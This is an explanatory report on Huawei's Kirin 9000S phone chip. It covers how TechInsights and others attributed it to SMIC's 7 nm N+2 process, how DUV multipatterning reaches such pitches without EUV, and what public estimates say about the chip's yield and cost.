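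Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, was visiting China when Huawei released the phone, and many Chinese social media users took the timing as a message to her. Fortune's *Why Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei smartphone incredibly disturbing* (2023) treats it as a coincidence. The leaks or Apple's iPhone launch two weeks later would explain the date just as well.

Huawei did not name the phone's processor. Bicheno (2023), in *Huawei launches new flagship phone but who made its chips?*, noticed that the specification sheet left out both the processor and the supported networks, although the sheet for Huawei's P60 Pro covered them in exhaustive detail. Buyers' speed tests soon showed downloads of up to 500 megabits a second, about as fast as an iPhone 14 Pro on 5G, and the benchmarking app AnTuTu identified the chip as a Kirin 9000S. AnTuTu also reported twelve cores.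 The chip has eight, but four of them can each run two tasks at once, and the app had apparently counted those twice.

The Kirin name did not identify the manufacturer, because HiSilicon uses it whichever foundry makes the chip. TSMC had made the Kirin 9000 on its 5 nm process in 2020, before the US cut Huawei off, so the new phone might have contained leftover stock. HotHardware's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro With Kirin 9000S Tested* mentions another theory, that the processor was really a 14 nm chip.

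### How a laboratory identifies a process

TechInsights took the phone apart for Bloomberg News, which published the result on 4 September (OODA Loop, *Huawei Teardown Shows Chip Breakthrough in Blow to US Sanctions*, 2023). The phone had gone on sale six days earlier and started shipping the day before.

Markings often identify a chip's designer and part, but the marking on this die, Hi36A0 GFCV120, was little help. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s Hi36A0 GFCV120 SMIC 7 nm N+2 FinFET Process* notes that Huawei phones from 2020 and 2021 with Kirin 9000-series processors had similar markings, so anyone relying on the markings alone could have mistaken this chip for an old TSMC one.

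The laboratory therefore has to look at how the chip is built. *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*, by Torrance and James, describes the usual procedure. Technicians dissolve the package in acid, which leaves the die unharmed. They can then strip the die one layer at a time by etching and polishing, and photograph each layer from above. These photographs show the chip's layout but reveal little about how the fab made it. The main evidence for that is a cross-section, a slice cut down through all the layers. An electron microscope shows the shapes in the slice, and the X-rays the slice emits under the beam show which elements it contains. A 25 nm gate is fewer than 70 silicon atoms long. James wrote in *Silicon Chip Teardown to the Atomic Scale* in 2010 that features had become so small that high-resolution transmission microscopes, which send electrons through a very thin slice,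 were obligatory.

Engineers then measure the pitches, which are the spacings between repeated features. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, lists three key ones: those of the fins, the gates, and the wires in the second metal layer. Engineers also measure the memory cells and the standard cell, the small block of transistors that designers repeat to build logic. They compare all these measurements with those from chips of known origin. A cut can easily land in the wrong place. When Ahmad and Wagner took apart a later Huawei processor in 2026, one slice meant for the graphics logic went through the adjacent memory, and the strange fin pattern puzzled them until they found the mistake with X-ray analysis.

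Assigning a node takes some judgement, even with good measurements. The 2022 mining chip had the same gate and metal pitches as TSMC's 10 nm process and its fins were further apart, so Jones could have called it a relaxed 10 nm chip based on those figures. But its standard cells were only six wiring tracks high, compared with 8.25 in TSMC's process, and SMIC had also narrowed the gap between neighbouring cells. Both changes fit more transistors into the same area without tighter pitches.

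### What TechInsights found

The Kirin 9000S die measured 107 mm², 2 percent more than the 105 mm² of the Kirin 9000. TechInsights attributed it to SMIC based on "various identifying features on the die", which its announcement did not list. The first measurements showed features smaller than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but larger than those of a 5 nm process. The spacing of the gates, fins and lower metal wires then showed that the chip was made on a 7 nm process, which TechInsights identified as N+2.

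TechInsights reached this conclusion after about 24 hours of analysis, although its *Industry-Leading Reverse Engineering* says even a high-level chip teardown may take weeks. Its later *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* describes thirteen layers of metal, six-track cells and the same narrow gap between cells as on the mining chip. It gives the die's dimensions as 10.50 by 10.23 mm inside the protective seal around its edge, which matches the 107 mm² announced in September. The die's area is nearly 111 mm² when measured to the outer edge.

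Yole Group, a second laboratory, was more cautious about the manufacturer. Its *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s SoC in HUAWEI Mate 60 Pro* confirmed that the chip was fabricated differently from the Kirin 9000, but only "assumed" that the process was SMIC's N+2. That difference is enough to rule out leftover Kirin 9000 chips. The attribution to SMIC depends more on TechInsights, which had already examined SMIC's 14 nm and N+1 chips. Ahmad and Wagner, whose firm now competes with TechInsights and openly disparages it, also put the Kirin 9000S on N+2.

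A later case suggests that TechInsights was not inclined to find Chinese breakthroughs. In late 2023 Huawei released a laptop, the Qingyun L540, with a 5 nm processor, and people speculated that SMIC had made this chip too. TechInsights took the laptop apart, again for Bloomberg, and found a TSMC chip from 2020, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Teardown Shows 5nm Chip Made in Taiwan, Not China* (2024). Tech Wire Asia's *Huawei* adds that the chip's packaging dated from week 35 of 2020, just before Huawei lost access to TSMC.

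The phone chip was also much harder to make than the mining chip, which repeats one small calculating circuit. A phone processor is a system-on-chip, which combines many components on one die, including general-purpose cores, graphics and image processing. Its cores need large blocks of fast memory close by, called SRAM, which usually takes six transistors per bit. Fabs shrink SRAM cells with special layout rules, so a process can have compact logic but lack compact memory. TechInsights had suspected this of the mining chip, as quoted in eeNews Europe's *Misplaced outrage over near 7nm SMIC chip*. When the phone arrived in its laboratory, the firm wrote that finding N+2 with built-in SRAM would be a "big milestone" for China's industry. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* reports that it found this. It was the most advanced process TechInsights had seen a Chinese foundry use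 commercially, without EUV, for a full system-on-chip. However, Ahmad and Wagner describe N+2's SRAM cells as unusually large for a 7 nm-class process.

The die also contains a 5G modem, which connects the phone to the mobile network. After losing TSMC, Huawei had used Qualcomm processors that US controls limited to 4G. In *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, James considers the Kirin 9000S equal in features to Qualcomm's phone chips and a step ahead of Apple, which still used a separate modem. The laboratory confirmed that the phone works on 5G, but TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro ALN-AL00 Smartphone* adds that it did not appear to handle the latest version of the standard and might support only the frequencies used in China. The surrounding radio parts had also improved. TechInsights' *Mate 60 Pro mobile RF architecture proves Huawei can compete* concludes that China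 had narrowed but not closed the gap with Western suppliers.

### Die size, density and speed

A die's area depends on how much the designers put on it as well as on how tightly the fab can pack it. The two chips have different designs, so their similar areas, 107 mm² and 105 mm², don't establish that SMIC had nearly matched TSMC's 5 nm process.

SMIC's process was clearly less dense than TSMC's. Ahmad and Wagner give a standard-cell height of 252 nm for N+2, and their comparison with its successor, N+3, implies a gate pitch of about 63 nm. They found 240 nm and 57 nm for N6, a refinement of TSMC's 7 nm process. An N+2 cell the same number of gates wide therefore takes up about 16 percent more area. Scaling their density figure for N+3 by cell size gives roughly 93 million transistors per square millimetre for N+2, against about 138 million for TSMC's 5 nm process. At that ratio, SMIC would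 have needed around 155 mm² to make the Kirin 9000. This estimate is probably too high, because memory and radio circuits shrink less than logic from one node to the next, but the design would certainly not have fitted into 107 mm².

The Kirin 9000S has two cores for neural-network calculations, where the Kirin 9000 had three, and Ahmad and Wagner think HiSilicon dropped one to save area. HiSilicon also replaced much of the rest of the design. Yole Group lists Arm processor cores, a 24-core Arm graphics unit and 15.3 billion transistors in the Kirin 9000. Tom's Hardware's *Die Shot of HiSilicon's Sanction-Busting Kirin 9000s Chip Revealed* describes a photograph of the newer die, which shows custom processor and graphics cores alongside a very large modem. The new graphics unit has four cores, but comparing that number with the Kirin 9000's 24 means little because the cores are different.

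The phone was two or three years behind the fastest phones. Its early AnTuTu score of 699,783 was slightly above the iPhone 12 Pro's 683,146 and well below the 935,157 of the iPhone 14 Pro, then Apple's latest. *Huawei's Sanctions-Evading Kirin 9000S Tested*, from Tom's Hardware, makes a more useful comparison with the Kirin 9000. The new chip was 4 percent faster on a single task and 17 percent faster on many at once in Geekbench 6's test of the main processor. However, it was 33 percent slower in AnTuTu's graphics test and considerably less power-efficient.

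The chip's main weakness was its power consumption. Gizchina's *Kirin 9000S CPU-GPU Performance Breakdown* (2023) reports tests by the Chinese reviewer Geek Bay, in which the chip's largest core was slower than its counterpart in Qualcomm's Snapdragon 888, a chip for 2021 phones, and drew about 1 watt more. The Kirin 9000S did better with all its cores running. Gadgetbyte Nepal's *Huawei Kirin 9000S* reports a peak power draw of almost 13 watts and ranks the chip above the Snapdragon 888 for efficiency, but below both the Kirin 9000 and the Snapdragon 865, a 7 nm chip that TSMC made for 2020 phones. The comparison with the 865 suggests that SMIC's 7 nm process was less efficient than TSMC's, although differences in design could account for some of the gap.

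### Yield, tools and the Korean memory

A phone contains only chips that passed their tests, so taking more phones apart would not show how many dies SMIC discarded. The cost of each chip depends on that number, so Yole Group had to assume yields in its cost estimate. Teardowns also don't show how many chips the fab made.

The machines SMIC used are equally hard to identify. Answering questions about the mining chip for TechInsights in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, Abt explained that analysis shows structures, materials and dimensions but cannot identify the tools that produced them. An engineer can often work out that the fab deposited a film and then etched it, but not whose etcher it used. Nor can a die photograph show whether anyone broke the law, though Tom's Hardware wrote that SMIC had provided the chip to Huawei "in violation of US sanctions".

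The phone's memory raised the same problem, even though its manufacturer was known. TechInsights found working memory and flash storage from South Korea's SK Hynix in a phone whose other parts came almost entirely from Chinese suppliers, TechCentral reports. SK Hynix said it had stopped doing business with Huawei when the US restrictions began and was investigating. It also reported the discovery to BIS, according to Asia Business Daily's *'SK Bandochae' in Huawei's New Phone... Samsung Memory Can't Be Assured Either*. Dan Hutcheson, TechInsights' vice chair, told CNN that the big question was "whether any laws were violated".

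Huawei could have stockpiled the memory before the restrictions or bought it through a third party (Global Voices, 2023). The working-memory chip's history makes a third party more likely. TechInsights' *SK hynix Powers Huawei Mate 60 Pro* (2023) traces its first known use to a Lenovo phone from 2021, after the restrictions on Huawei had tightened in 2020. By 2023 the chip was also in a Xiaomi phone and two other Huawei models, so there were probably plenty in circulation. Either way, the memory concerns the controls on sales to Huawei, not the October 2022 fab rule.

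### The design software

Hutcheson thought people were overlooking the question of where HiSilicon had got its design tools. Engineers cannot lay out billions of transistors by hand, so they use electronic design automation (EDA) software. Three suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens' Mentor business, had about 75 percent of the world market in 2021. All three are based in the United States, and Huawei's place on the Entity List cut it off from them. Hutcheson raised the question at a Nikkei Asia webinar and said that nobody could tell the answer from the chip. DIGITIMES Asia, which reported the exchange, collected several possible answers.

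One suggested explanation for how Huawei designed the Kirin 9000S was that EDA software was readily available in China, because BIS restricted it as a category only for gate-all-around transistors and the chip uses FinFETs. That was true for most Chinese companies, but Huawei was on the Entity List, so it still needed someone to break the rules or software obtained before 2019. Another suggestion was that HiSilicon had merely adjusted the Kirin 9000. The new processor and graphics cores are evidence against this, as is the change of foundry, since SMIC's 7 nm process cannot directly use a layout made for TSMC's 5 nm process. Reusing parts of the design would have saved work, but the engineers would still have needed software to lay them out again.

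Chinese software is a more serious possibility. Empyrean, the country's largest EDA company, said in early 2023 that it fully supported 7 nm. But Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in March 2023 that Huawei and its partners had basically completed tools for chips as advanced as 14 nm and would verify them that year, according to TechCentral. Given the time a wafer spends in the fab, HiSilicon must have finished designing the Kirin 9000S by about the time Xu spoke, and probably well before. Ahmad and Wagner argue that the Kirin 9000S and later chips make it clear that Huawei had domestic tools, but the chips would look the same if Huawei had designed them with old American software.

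A former employee of a HiSilicon subsidiary in Belgium told DIGITIMES Asia that when the ban came in 2019, the company bought an enormous number of ten-year licences for design software that already supported 7 nm. Those licences would have been valid throughout the design of the Kirin 9000S. The account comes from one anonymous person, and industry experts also raised the possibility of pirated software, but the licences would explain the design without a sudden breakthrough in Chinese EDA. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Peking University builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's LogicFolding architecture* still put the combined Chinese market share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens at over 80 percent.

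## How 7 nm features are made without EUV

The tightest wires on N+2, the process SMIC used for the Kirin 9000S, are about 40 nm apart, centre to centre. A DUV scanner cannot print lines closer together than about 76 nm in a single exposure. SMIC got past this limit the same way TSMC and Intel had, by building each fine pattern in several coarser steps. This takes more masks and more time than EUV and leaves less room for error.

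### The finest pattern one exposure can print

The smallest pattern a scanner can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on its lens:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

ASML calls this the Rayleigh criterion and describes the numerical aperture (NA) as a measure of how much light the optics can collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process and has a physical lower limit of 0.25.

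That limit arises because closely spaced lines on the mask split the light into separate beams, which leave at wider angles as the lines get closer together. If only one beam enters the lens, it lights the wafer evenly and no lines appear. The lens must collect at least two beams to form the lines, and at k₁ = 0.25 it is just wide enough to do so.

Immersion DUV machines use 193 nm light and have an NA of 1.35. At the theoretical limit, where k₁ is 0.25, the half-pitch is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm, which gives a pitch of about 72 nm. No fab can manufacture at this limit. Burn Lin, the former TSMC research executive who invented immersion lithography, put the practical limit at a k₁ of 0.28. *Optical lithography with and without NGL for single-digit nanometer nodes* (Lin, 2015) gives the corresponding half-pitch as 40 nm and the pitch as 80 nm.

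The machines on sale do about as well as Lin's figure suggests. ASML's product page for the *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, the scanner that matters most in SMIC's case, gives a resolution of 40 nm when light reaches the mask from four directions and 38 nm when it comes from two. The two-sided arrangement is sharpest for lines that all run the same way. These resolutions are half-pitches, so a scanner with "38 nm resolution" can print lines 76 nm apart but not wires 40 nm apart. According to WikiChip, an online reference work on chips, 76 nm is also the finest pitch that TSMC prints with one exposure in its 7 nm process.

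The other terms in the formula leave little room for improvement. Water would allow an NA of up to 1.44, but Lin argues that a lens beyond 1.35 would be extremely expensive and might keep less of the wafer in focus. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* describes how k₁ has been lowered. The scanner lights the mask at an angle, an array of 4,000 tiny mirrors shapes the beam to suit each pattern, and software distorts the shapes on the mask so that they print correctly on the wafer. The industry had already used such methods to get k₁ below 0.3.

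EUV machines print finer features than DUV machines because their light has a much shorter wavelength, even though their NA is much smaller. With 13.5 nm light and an NA of 0.33, the theoretical minimum half-pitch is about 10 nm. In 2015 Lin thought a k₁ below 0.4 would be as hard for EUV as 0.28 was for immersion, which implies a half-pitch of about 16 nm. Later machines did better, and Semiconductor Engineering's *What's Next for EUV* gives 13 nm, or a pitch of 26 nm. Even on Lin's more cautious figure, one EUV exposure can print wires 40 nm apart with some margin.

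### Splitting a pattern between exposures

The most direct way to print finer patterns with DUV is to split the lines between two masks. The fab coats the wafer with light-sensitive resist, prints every other line and etches those lines into a layer underneath. It then coats the wafer again, prints the remaining lines in the gaps and etches a second time. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE), or LELELE if there is a third round.

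In principle, two rounds of patterning halve the pitch, from 80 nm to 40 nm. *7nm lithography choices*, Semiconductor Engineering's early 2016 survey of the industry's options, puts the reduction at only 30 percent, which would take an 80 nm pitch to 56 nm. One reason not to go all the way to 40 nm is that the second set of lines never lands exactly where it should. Suppose lines 20 nm wide should be 20 nm apart. If the second exposure lands 3 nm to the left, every other gap shrinks to 17 nm and the rest grow to 23 nm. Wires that are too close interfere with each other's signals, and a large enough error joins them.

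### Letting the sidewalls set the spacing

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids this error because it creates all the lines from a single exposure. To make lines 40 nm apart, a fab can proceed like this:

1. It prints parallel core lines 80 nm apart, which one exposure can manage, and etches them down to a width of 20 nm.
2. It coats everything with a film 20 nm thick, which covers the tops of the cores, their sides and the floor between them.
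3. It etches straight down. This clears the film from the tops and the floor but leaves the parts that cling to the sides, since the film is much deeper there.
4. It dissolves the cores. Each core leaves behind two sidewalls, so there are now twice as many lines as the scanner printed, and they are 40 nm apart.
5. It etches the pattern of the sidewalls into the material below.

The film's thickness sets the width of the lines, and the fab can control that thickness more precisely than a scanner can align a second exposure. But errors in the width of the cores make the gaps between lines uneven. If the cores come out at 22 nm instead of 20, the gaps they leave are 22 nm wide and the gaps that alternate with them are only 18.

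With self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), the fab does this twice, using the first set of sidewalls to shape a new set of cores. WikiChip Fuse's article *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* describes how Intel makes the fins in its 10 nm process. Intel prints cores 136 nm apart, gets sidewalls at 68 nm, transfers them to a second sacrificial layer and ends with fins at 34 nm. SAQP takes only three more etches and one more deposition than SADP, with no further exposure. The gaps in an SAQP pattern are hard to keep even because they come from three different sources. Rick Gottscho of the toolmaker Lam Research told Semiconductor Engineering that the three resulting dimensions "all must be identical".

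One exposure reaches a pitch of 76 to 80 nm, so SADP reaches about 40 nm and SAQP about 20 nm. These limits apply to long, parallel, evenly spaced lines, and no circuit consists only of those. The sidewalls also run around the ends of each core, so every pair of lines starts out as a closed loop. The fab has to cut the loops open and then cut the lines wherever one wire should stop and another begin.

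Each set of cuts needs an exposure, which the scanner must place accurately. With lines 20 nm wide and 20 nm apart, a cut must remove the whole width of one line without touching its neighbours. The best cut is 40 nm wide and extends 10 nm into the gap on each side, which leaves a margin of 10 nm for errors in its size and position combined. Where cuts are close together, the fab must divide them among several masks. The small holes that connect one layer of wiring to the next raise the same problem. Harry Levinson, then head of technology research at the foundry GlobalFoundries, told Semiconductor Engineering that DUV could make nice lines and spaces, and that the difficulty would come from the cuts and contact holes.

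### N+2 beside TSMC's 7 nm and Intel's 10 nm

SMIC chose dimensions for N+2 that are mostly within reach of double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner's comparison of N+2 with its successor gives a cell height of 252 nm and a gate pitch of about 63 nm. The wires are about 40 nm apart in the lowest layer, about 42 nm in the next two, and 44 nm in the fourth.

These figures are consistent with each other. Six wiring tracks at 42 nm add up to 252 nm, and TechInsights had separately reported six-track cells. Ahmad and Wagner also report that N+2 has three lines in its second wiring layer for every two gates, which matches the ratio of 63 to 42.

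SMIC's N+2 process differed only slightly from N+1, its first 7 nm-class process. Jones had found that the 2022 mining chip, made on N+1, had the same gate and metal pitches as TSMC's 10 nm process. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm* gives those pitches as 66 nm and 42 nm. From N+1 to N+2, therefore, the gates moved about 5 percent closer together and the main wiring hardly changed.

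TSMC and Intel had made comparable processes without EUV. WikiChip gives the dimensions of TSMC's 7 nm process, and TechInsights' *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (2018) gives the pitches its laboratory measured in Intel's first 10 nm laptop chip. The TSMC figures below are for its denser type of cell.

| Process | Gate pitch | Tightest wire pitch | Cell height | Patterning of the tightest wires |
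|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | about 63 nm | about 40 nm | 252 nm | double |
| TSMC 7 nm | 57 nm | 40 nm | 240 nm | double |
| Intel 10 nm | 54 nm | 36 nm | 272 nm | quadruple |

The entry for SMIC's patterning is inferred from the wire pitch. TSMC used double patterning at the same pitch, and with SADP the cores would be 80 nm apart, just within range of a single exposure. Intel took a harder route with a wire pitch of 36 nm. In Semiconductor Digest (2017), James recalled thinking, before Intel announced that pitch, that SAQP would be "really ambitious" for wiring. James explained that a fab needs either SAQP or three rounds of litho-etch for pitches below 40 nm. Judged by pitch, SMIC was attempting something easier in 2023 than Intel had in 2017.

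TSMC's fins have a pitch of 30 nm and Intel's 34 nm, both too fine for SADP, and both companies' cells are eight fin pitches high. An N+2 cell with the same arrangement would have a fin pitch of 31.5 nm and would need SAQP. SMIC may have arranged its cells differently, but quadruple patterning of fins was ordinary practice by then.

N+2 has looser pitches than TSMC's original 7 nm process but packs in transistors about as tightly. TSMC reported in 2019 that its N6 process has about 18 percent more logic density than the original. Ahmad and Wagner put N6 at 107.7 million transistors per square millimetre, so the original should have about 91 million. Scaling from the same work gives a rough estimate of 93 million for N+2. TechInsights' analysis put Intel's process at 100.8 million. SMIC apparently made up for its looser pitches with layout changes, such as the narrower gap between neighbouring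 cells.

Nothing in the chip's structure required EUV, but microscopy could not rule out its use. Ahmad and Wagner write that their cross-sections can distinguish double from quadruple patterning but do not reveal the wavelength the fab used. The stronger evidence that SMIC used only DUV is that nobody had been allowed to sell it an EUV machine.

### More masks and a longer route through the fab

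Each extra exposure normally needs its own mask, so the number of masks is a convenient measure of how much work multipatterning adds. TSMC has published only relative mask counts for its nodes, in a bar chart. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* measured the bars and assumed about 60 masks for the 16 nm node. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* made the same assumption and got slightly different numbers.

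| TSMC node | WikiChip Fuse | AnandTech |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nm, DUV | 60 | 60 |
| 10 nm, DUV | 78 | 80–85 |
| 7 nm, DUV | 87 | 90–95 |
| 5 nm, with EUV | 81 | 75–80 |
| 5 nm, if made with DUV alone | 115 | more than 110 |

By WikiChip Fuse's numbers, a fab without EUV would need about 42 percent more masks at 5 nm. The difference is smaller at 7 nm. WikiChip Fuse estimates that N7+, the version of TSMC's 7 nm process that used EUV for a few layers, needed about as many masks as the 10 nm node, which would be nine fewer than the DUV version. Samsung, which introduced EUV at 7 nm, claimed that its process used about 20 percent fewer masks than one without EUV, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Samsung Electronics starts production of EUV-based 7nm LPP process*.

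ASML has given a much larger reduction, from 34 lithography steps at 7 nm with immersion to 9 with EUV. Semiconductor Engineering, which reported the comparison, specifies that the lower figure is for "EUV alone". Neither number can cover a whole chip, which needs many more masks, and the foundries did not switch all their demanding layers to EUV at once. ASML also had a commercial interest in promoting its EUV machines. The comparison is still useful for the most difficult layers, where one EUV exposure can replace three or four DUV exposures.

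Extra masks also lengthen production, because with every exposure the fab coats the wafer, develops the resist, etches, cleans and measures. If a wafer with 87 masks spends two or three months in the fab, each mask accounts for a little under a day on average, and nine more would add about a week. TSMC was well placed to compare processes with different numbers of masks, since customers could move a finished 7 nm design to N6, which uses EUV for some layers. It reported that N6 could give better yield and shorter production cycles for the same products, and credited the smaller number of masks. TSMC was advertising N6, but it was also selling the older process and had little reason to disparage it.

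Despite these penalties, DUV was a reasonable choice at 7 nm. When TSMC was settling its process, EUV machines were slow and often out of service. Semiconductor Engineering reported in early 2016 that those in the field processed 75 wafers an hour and were available 70 to 80 percent of the time. Mark Phillips, Intel's director of lithography, said that an EUV exposure had to replace at least three DUV masks, along with other process steps, to pay for itself. Lin had reached nearly the same break-even point, projecting that 7 nm lithography with DUV alone would cost between 4 percent less and 5 percent more than a mixture of DUV and EUV if the EUV light source reached 250 watts.

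SADP and SAQP also restrict chip designers. Both techniques produce parallel lines, so wires that bend or change width are hard to make, and engineers have to build the circuit from straight segments. David Abercrombie of Mentor Graphics, a supplier of design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that layouts at advanced nodes were becoming more regular, partly for this reason.

When a layer is split between masks, any two shapes that are too close for one exposure must go on different masks. With two masks, this is impossible for three shapes that are all too close to one another, or for any other closed chain of an odd number of shapes, each too close to the next. Software can find such a chain and show it to the designer. There is no such simple rule for three or four masks, and Abercrombie warned that designers would find it much harder to see which part of the layout had caused an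 error. HiSilicon's engineers had to satisfy rules of this kind for SMIC's process after years of designing for TSMC's.

### Overlay and the choice of scanner

Overlay is the accuracy with which each layer lands on the ones below, and engineers measure it as an error in nanometres. Bart Paarhuis of the scanner maker ASML explains that when overlay is poor, features in neighbouring layers touch over a smaller area (quoted in Raaijmakers, 2021). This raises the electrical resistance, so the chip runs slower and uses more energy. A larger error can leave a connection open or create an unwanted one.

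Multipatterning makes overlay harder to control because there are more exposures to align. A scanner positions a new exposure by finding marks that an earlier one left on the wafer. If the layer below took three exposures, the new one can align directly with only one of them, and its position relative to the other two also depends on how well they were aligned with that one. Lin worked through a stack of three layers that are double-, triple- and double-patterned. The indirect alignment can double the overlay error. Lin adds that printing a single layer with EUV would not solve this as long as the layers around it still take several exposures.

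Overlay error can also come from the wafer itself. In one of Lin's examples, a titanium nitride film warped the wafer, and the overlay error was 8 nm, compared with 5.2 nm on a wafer without the film. Fabs can correct much of this by measuring the distortion and adjusting the exposure. In another example, such corrections reduced the remaining error from 3 nm to 1 nm in either direction. A fab therefore needs good measuring equipment and experienced engineers as well as good scanners, and SMIC had been running 7 nm wafers for about two years when the phone appeared.

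ASML's successive immersion scanners differ far more in overlay than in resolution. The NXT:1980Di, which ASML (2015) introduced for more demanding multiple patterning, has an overlay error of at most 1.6 nm when one machine prints both layers and 2.5 nm when two machines do. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* lists the same NA and resolution, 38 to 40 nm, for the next model. Raaijmakers reports an overlay error of 1.4 nm for that model and 1.0 nm for the NXT:2050i. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* gives 0.9 nm on one machine and 1.3 nm between machines. The newest model cannot print finer lines in one exposure, but it can place the second, third and fourth exposures more accurately.

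The 1980Di was good enough for 7 nm, since TSMC had used machines of that series to mass-produce its 7 nm chips. TSMC began volume production of its DUV-only process in April 2018 (Shilov, 2018, *TSMC*), and ASML was only starting to ship the next model, the 2000i, that August (Shilov, 2018, *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV*).

Lin's overlay targets support the same conclusion. For a 7 nm node with wires 30 nm apart, Lin suggested an overlay error of 1.5 nm on one machine and 2 nm between machines, but called these numbers reasonable speculation. The 1980Di narrowly misses both targets. But the tightest wires on N+2 are 40 nm apart, and if the targets scale with that spacing, they become 2 nm and about 2.7 nm. The 1980Di meets both, though with little margin when a wafer moves between machines. A fab can get the lower single-machine error by using the same scanner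 for all of a wafer's critical layers, but the wafer may then have to wait for that scanner while others are idle.

Estimates of how much further SMIC could go with these machines differed as soon as the phone appeared. In *Huawei's Kirin 9000S chip made by SMIC is only a breakout*, an analysis for DIGITIMES Asia, Liang reported Lin's estimate that immersion DUV could reach 5 nm at most, and that an acceptable yield there would be very hard to achieve. James thought multipatterning could take SMIC to 5 nm, and potentially to 3 nm, if China was willing to ignore profit. Resolution alone would not stop SMIC at 5 nm, since WikiChip Fuse estimates that the tightest wires on TSMC's 5 nm process are about 30 nm apart and SAQP can reach 20 nm. The harder problem is placing all the cuts and connecting holes on well over a hundred masks accurately enough for a useful share of the dies to work.

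## Yield, cost and output of the phone chips

Asia Times reports that SMIC has never disclosed what share of its 7 nm dies work. Taking phones apart does not show it either, so outsiders rely on people in the industry, wafer prices, Huawei's shipments and SMIC's accounts. Each is weak evidence, but together they make some of the more extreme claims unlikely.

### Estimates of the yield

In September 2023 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk that he expected SMIC's yield to be worse than TSMC's but did not believe it was as low as 10 percent. He discussed a leak that SMIC's process had about twice as many defects per square centimetre as TSMC's, which he called hearsay. He also noted that the wires and fins looked straight in TechInsights' images, whereas a process with poor yield may produce wavy ones. Early buyers' speed tests seemed to vary little from phone to phone. By contrast,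 he said, two phones with the same Qualcomm processor, made by Samsung on a new, low-yielding process, could differ in speed by as much as 10 percent.

The straight wires and consistent speeds were observed in chips that Huawei had accepted, so they are limited evidence about yield. Some chips fail outright, and others work but are too slow or use too much power. A manufacturer that discarded every slow chip would sell phones that all performed alike, but its yield would be lower. The observations are a reason to doubt that the process was a disaster, but they aren't enough to estimate its yield.

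Later in 2023, CSIS cited industry sources who put the yield at roughly 50 percent. Reuters cited analysts who put it below 50 percent, and engineers quoted by Asia Times thought SMIC might reach 50 percent at 7 nm and 30 to 40 percent at 5 nm. These sources are all anonymous and may have been repeating one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

The *Financial Times* published a much lower estimate in February 2024. According to Asia Times, the newspaper's experts said that SMIC's 7 nm yield was less than one third of TSMC's, which would put it below 30 percent if TSMC's was around 90 percent. The *Financial Times* also reported that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for comparable processes.

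The later figures are mostly about SMIC's next process, N+3, often called 5 nm, and have even weaker support. Wccftech, a technology news site, covered one tipster's claim of a 60 to 70 percent yield and another's objection that the first had made it up. A 2025 forum post on SemiWiki, a chip industry website, mentions a reported 30 percent. According to Tom's Hardware, TechInsights had examined an N+3 chip and expected "significant yield challenges" but gave no figure. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) calls that chip production quality but predicts low yields for much larger AI chips.

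| Date | Source | Process | Yield | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Patel, on ChinaTalk | N+2 | above 10% | images, speed tests, a leak |
| 2023 | CSIS | N+2 | about 50% | industry interviews |
| by February 2024 | Reuters, via Asia Times | 7 nm | below 50% | unnamed analysts |
| February 2024 | *Financial Times*, via Asia Times | 7 nm | under a third of TSMC's | unnamed experts |
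| 2025 | forum post on SemiWiki | "5 nm" | 30% | unspecified report |
| about 2025 | Wccftech | "5 nm" | 60–70% | disputed tip |
| March 2026 | TechInsights | N+3 | no figure | teardown |

### TSMC's 76 percent

CSIS compared SMIC's 50 percent yield with the 76 percent that TSMC got from early 7 nm production in 2017, when it was not yet making phone processors at 7 nm. EE Times' *TSMC Tips 7+, 12, 22nm Nodes* (2017) reports that the 76 percent was for a 256-megabit SRAM, a memory chip that TSMC built to test the process. CDRinfo's *TSMC, Samsung Take Different Approaches For 7nm* (2017) gives the test chip's size as 42 mm², well under half the 107 mm² of the Kirin 9000S.

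The simplest model of how yield falls with die size assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single one ruins a die:

yield = e^(−DA)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. Their product is the average number of defects per die, and the formula gives the chance that a die has none. For the Kirin 9000S, A is 1.07, so a 50 percent yield implies about 0.65 defects per cm². For TSMC's test chip, A is 0.42, and a 76 percent yield also implies about 0.65. On these figures the two processes had about the same defect density, and TSMC's yield would also have been about 50 percent if its test chip had been as large as the Kirin 9000S.

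AnandTech made the same correction for an early 5 nm test chip, on which TSMC reported a yield of 80 percent. It estimated the chip's area at about 18 mm² and calculated that a 100 mm² phone processor with the same defect density would yield 32 percent, slightly more than the 28 percent given by the simple formula. If the 80 percent applied to the memory alone, AnandTech noted, the phone processor's yield would fall to about 5 percent. TSMC's 7 nm figure may also apply only to the memory, whose cells cover about 7 mm² of the 42 mm² chip. If TSMC ignored defects elsewhere on the chip, its process had a higher defect density at that point than SMIC's.

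The timing, however, favours TSMC. EE Times published the figure in March 2017. TSMC began risk production, a trial stage before a process is fully qualified, in April 2017, according to its annual report, and volume production followed a year later. SMIC's 50 percent is for a chip that was already on sale, and SMIC had by then been making simpler 7 nm chips for about two years.

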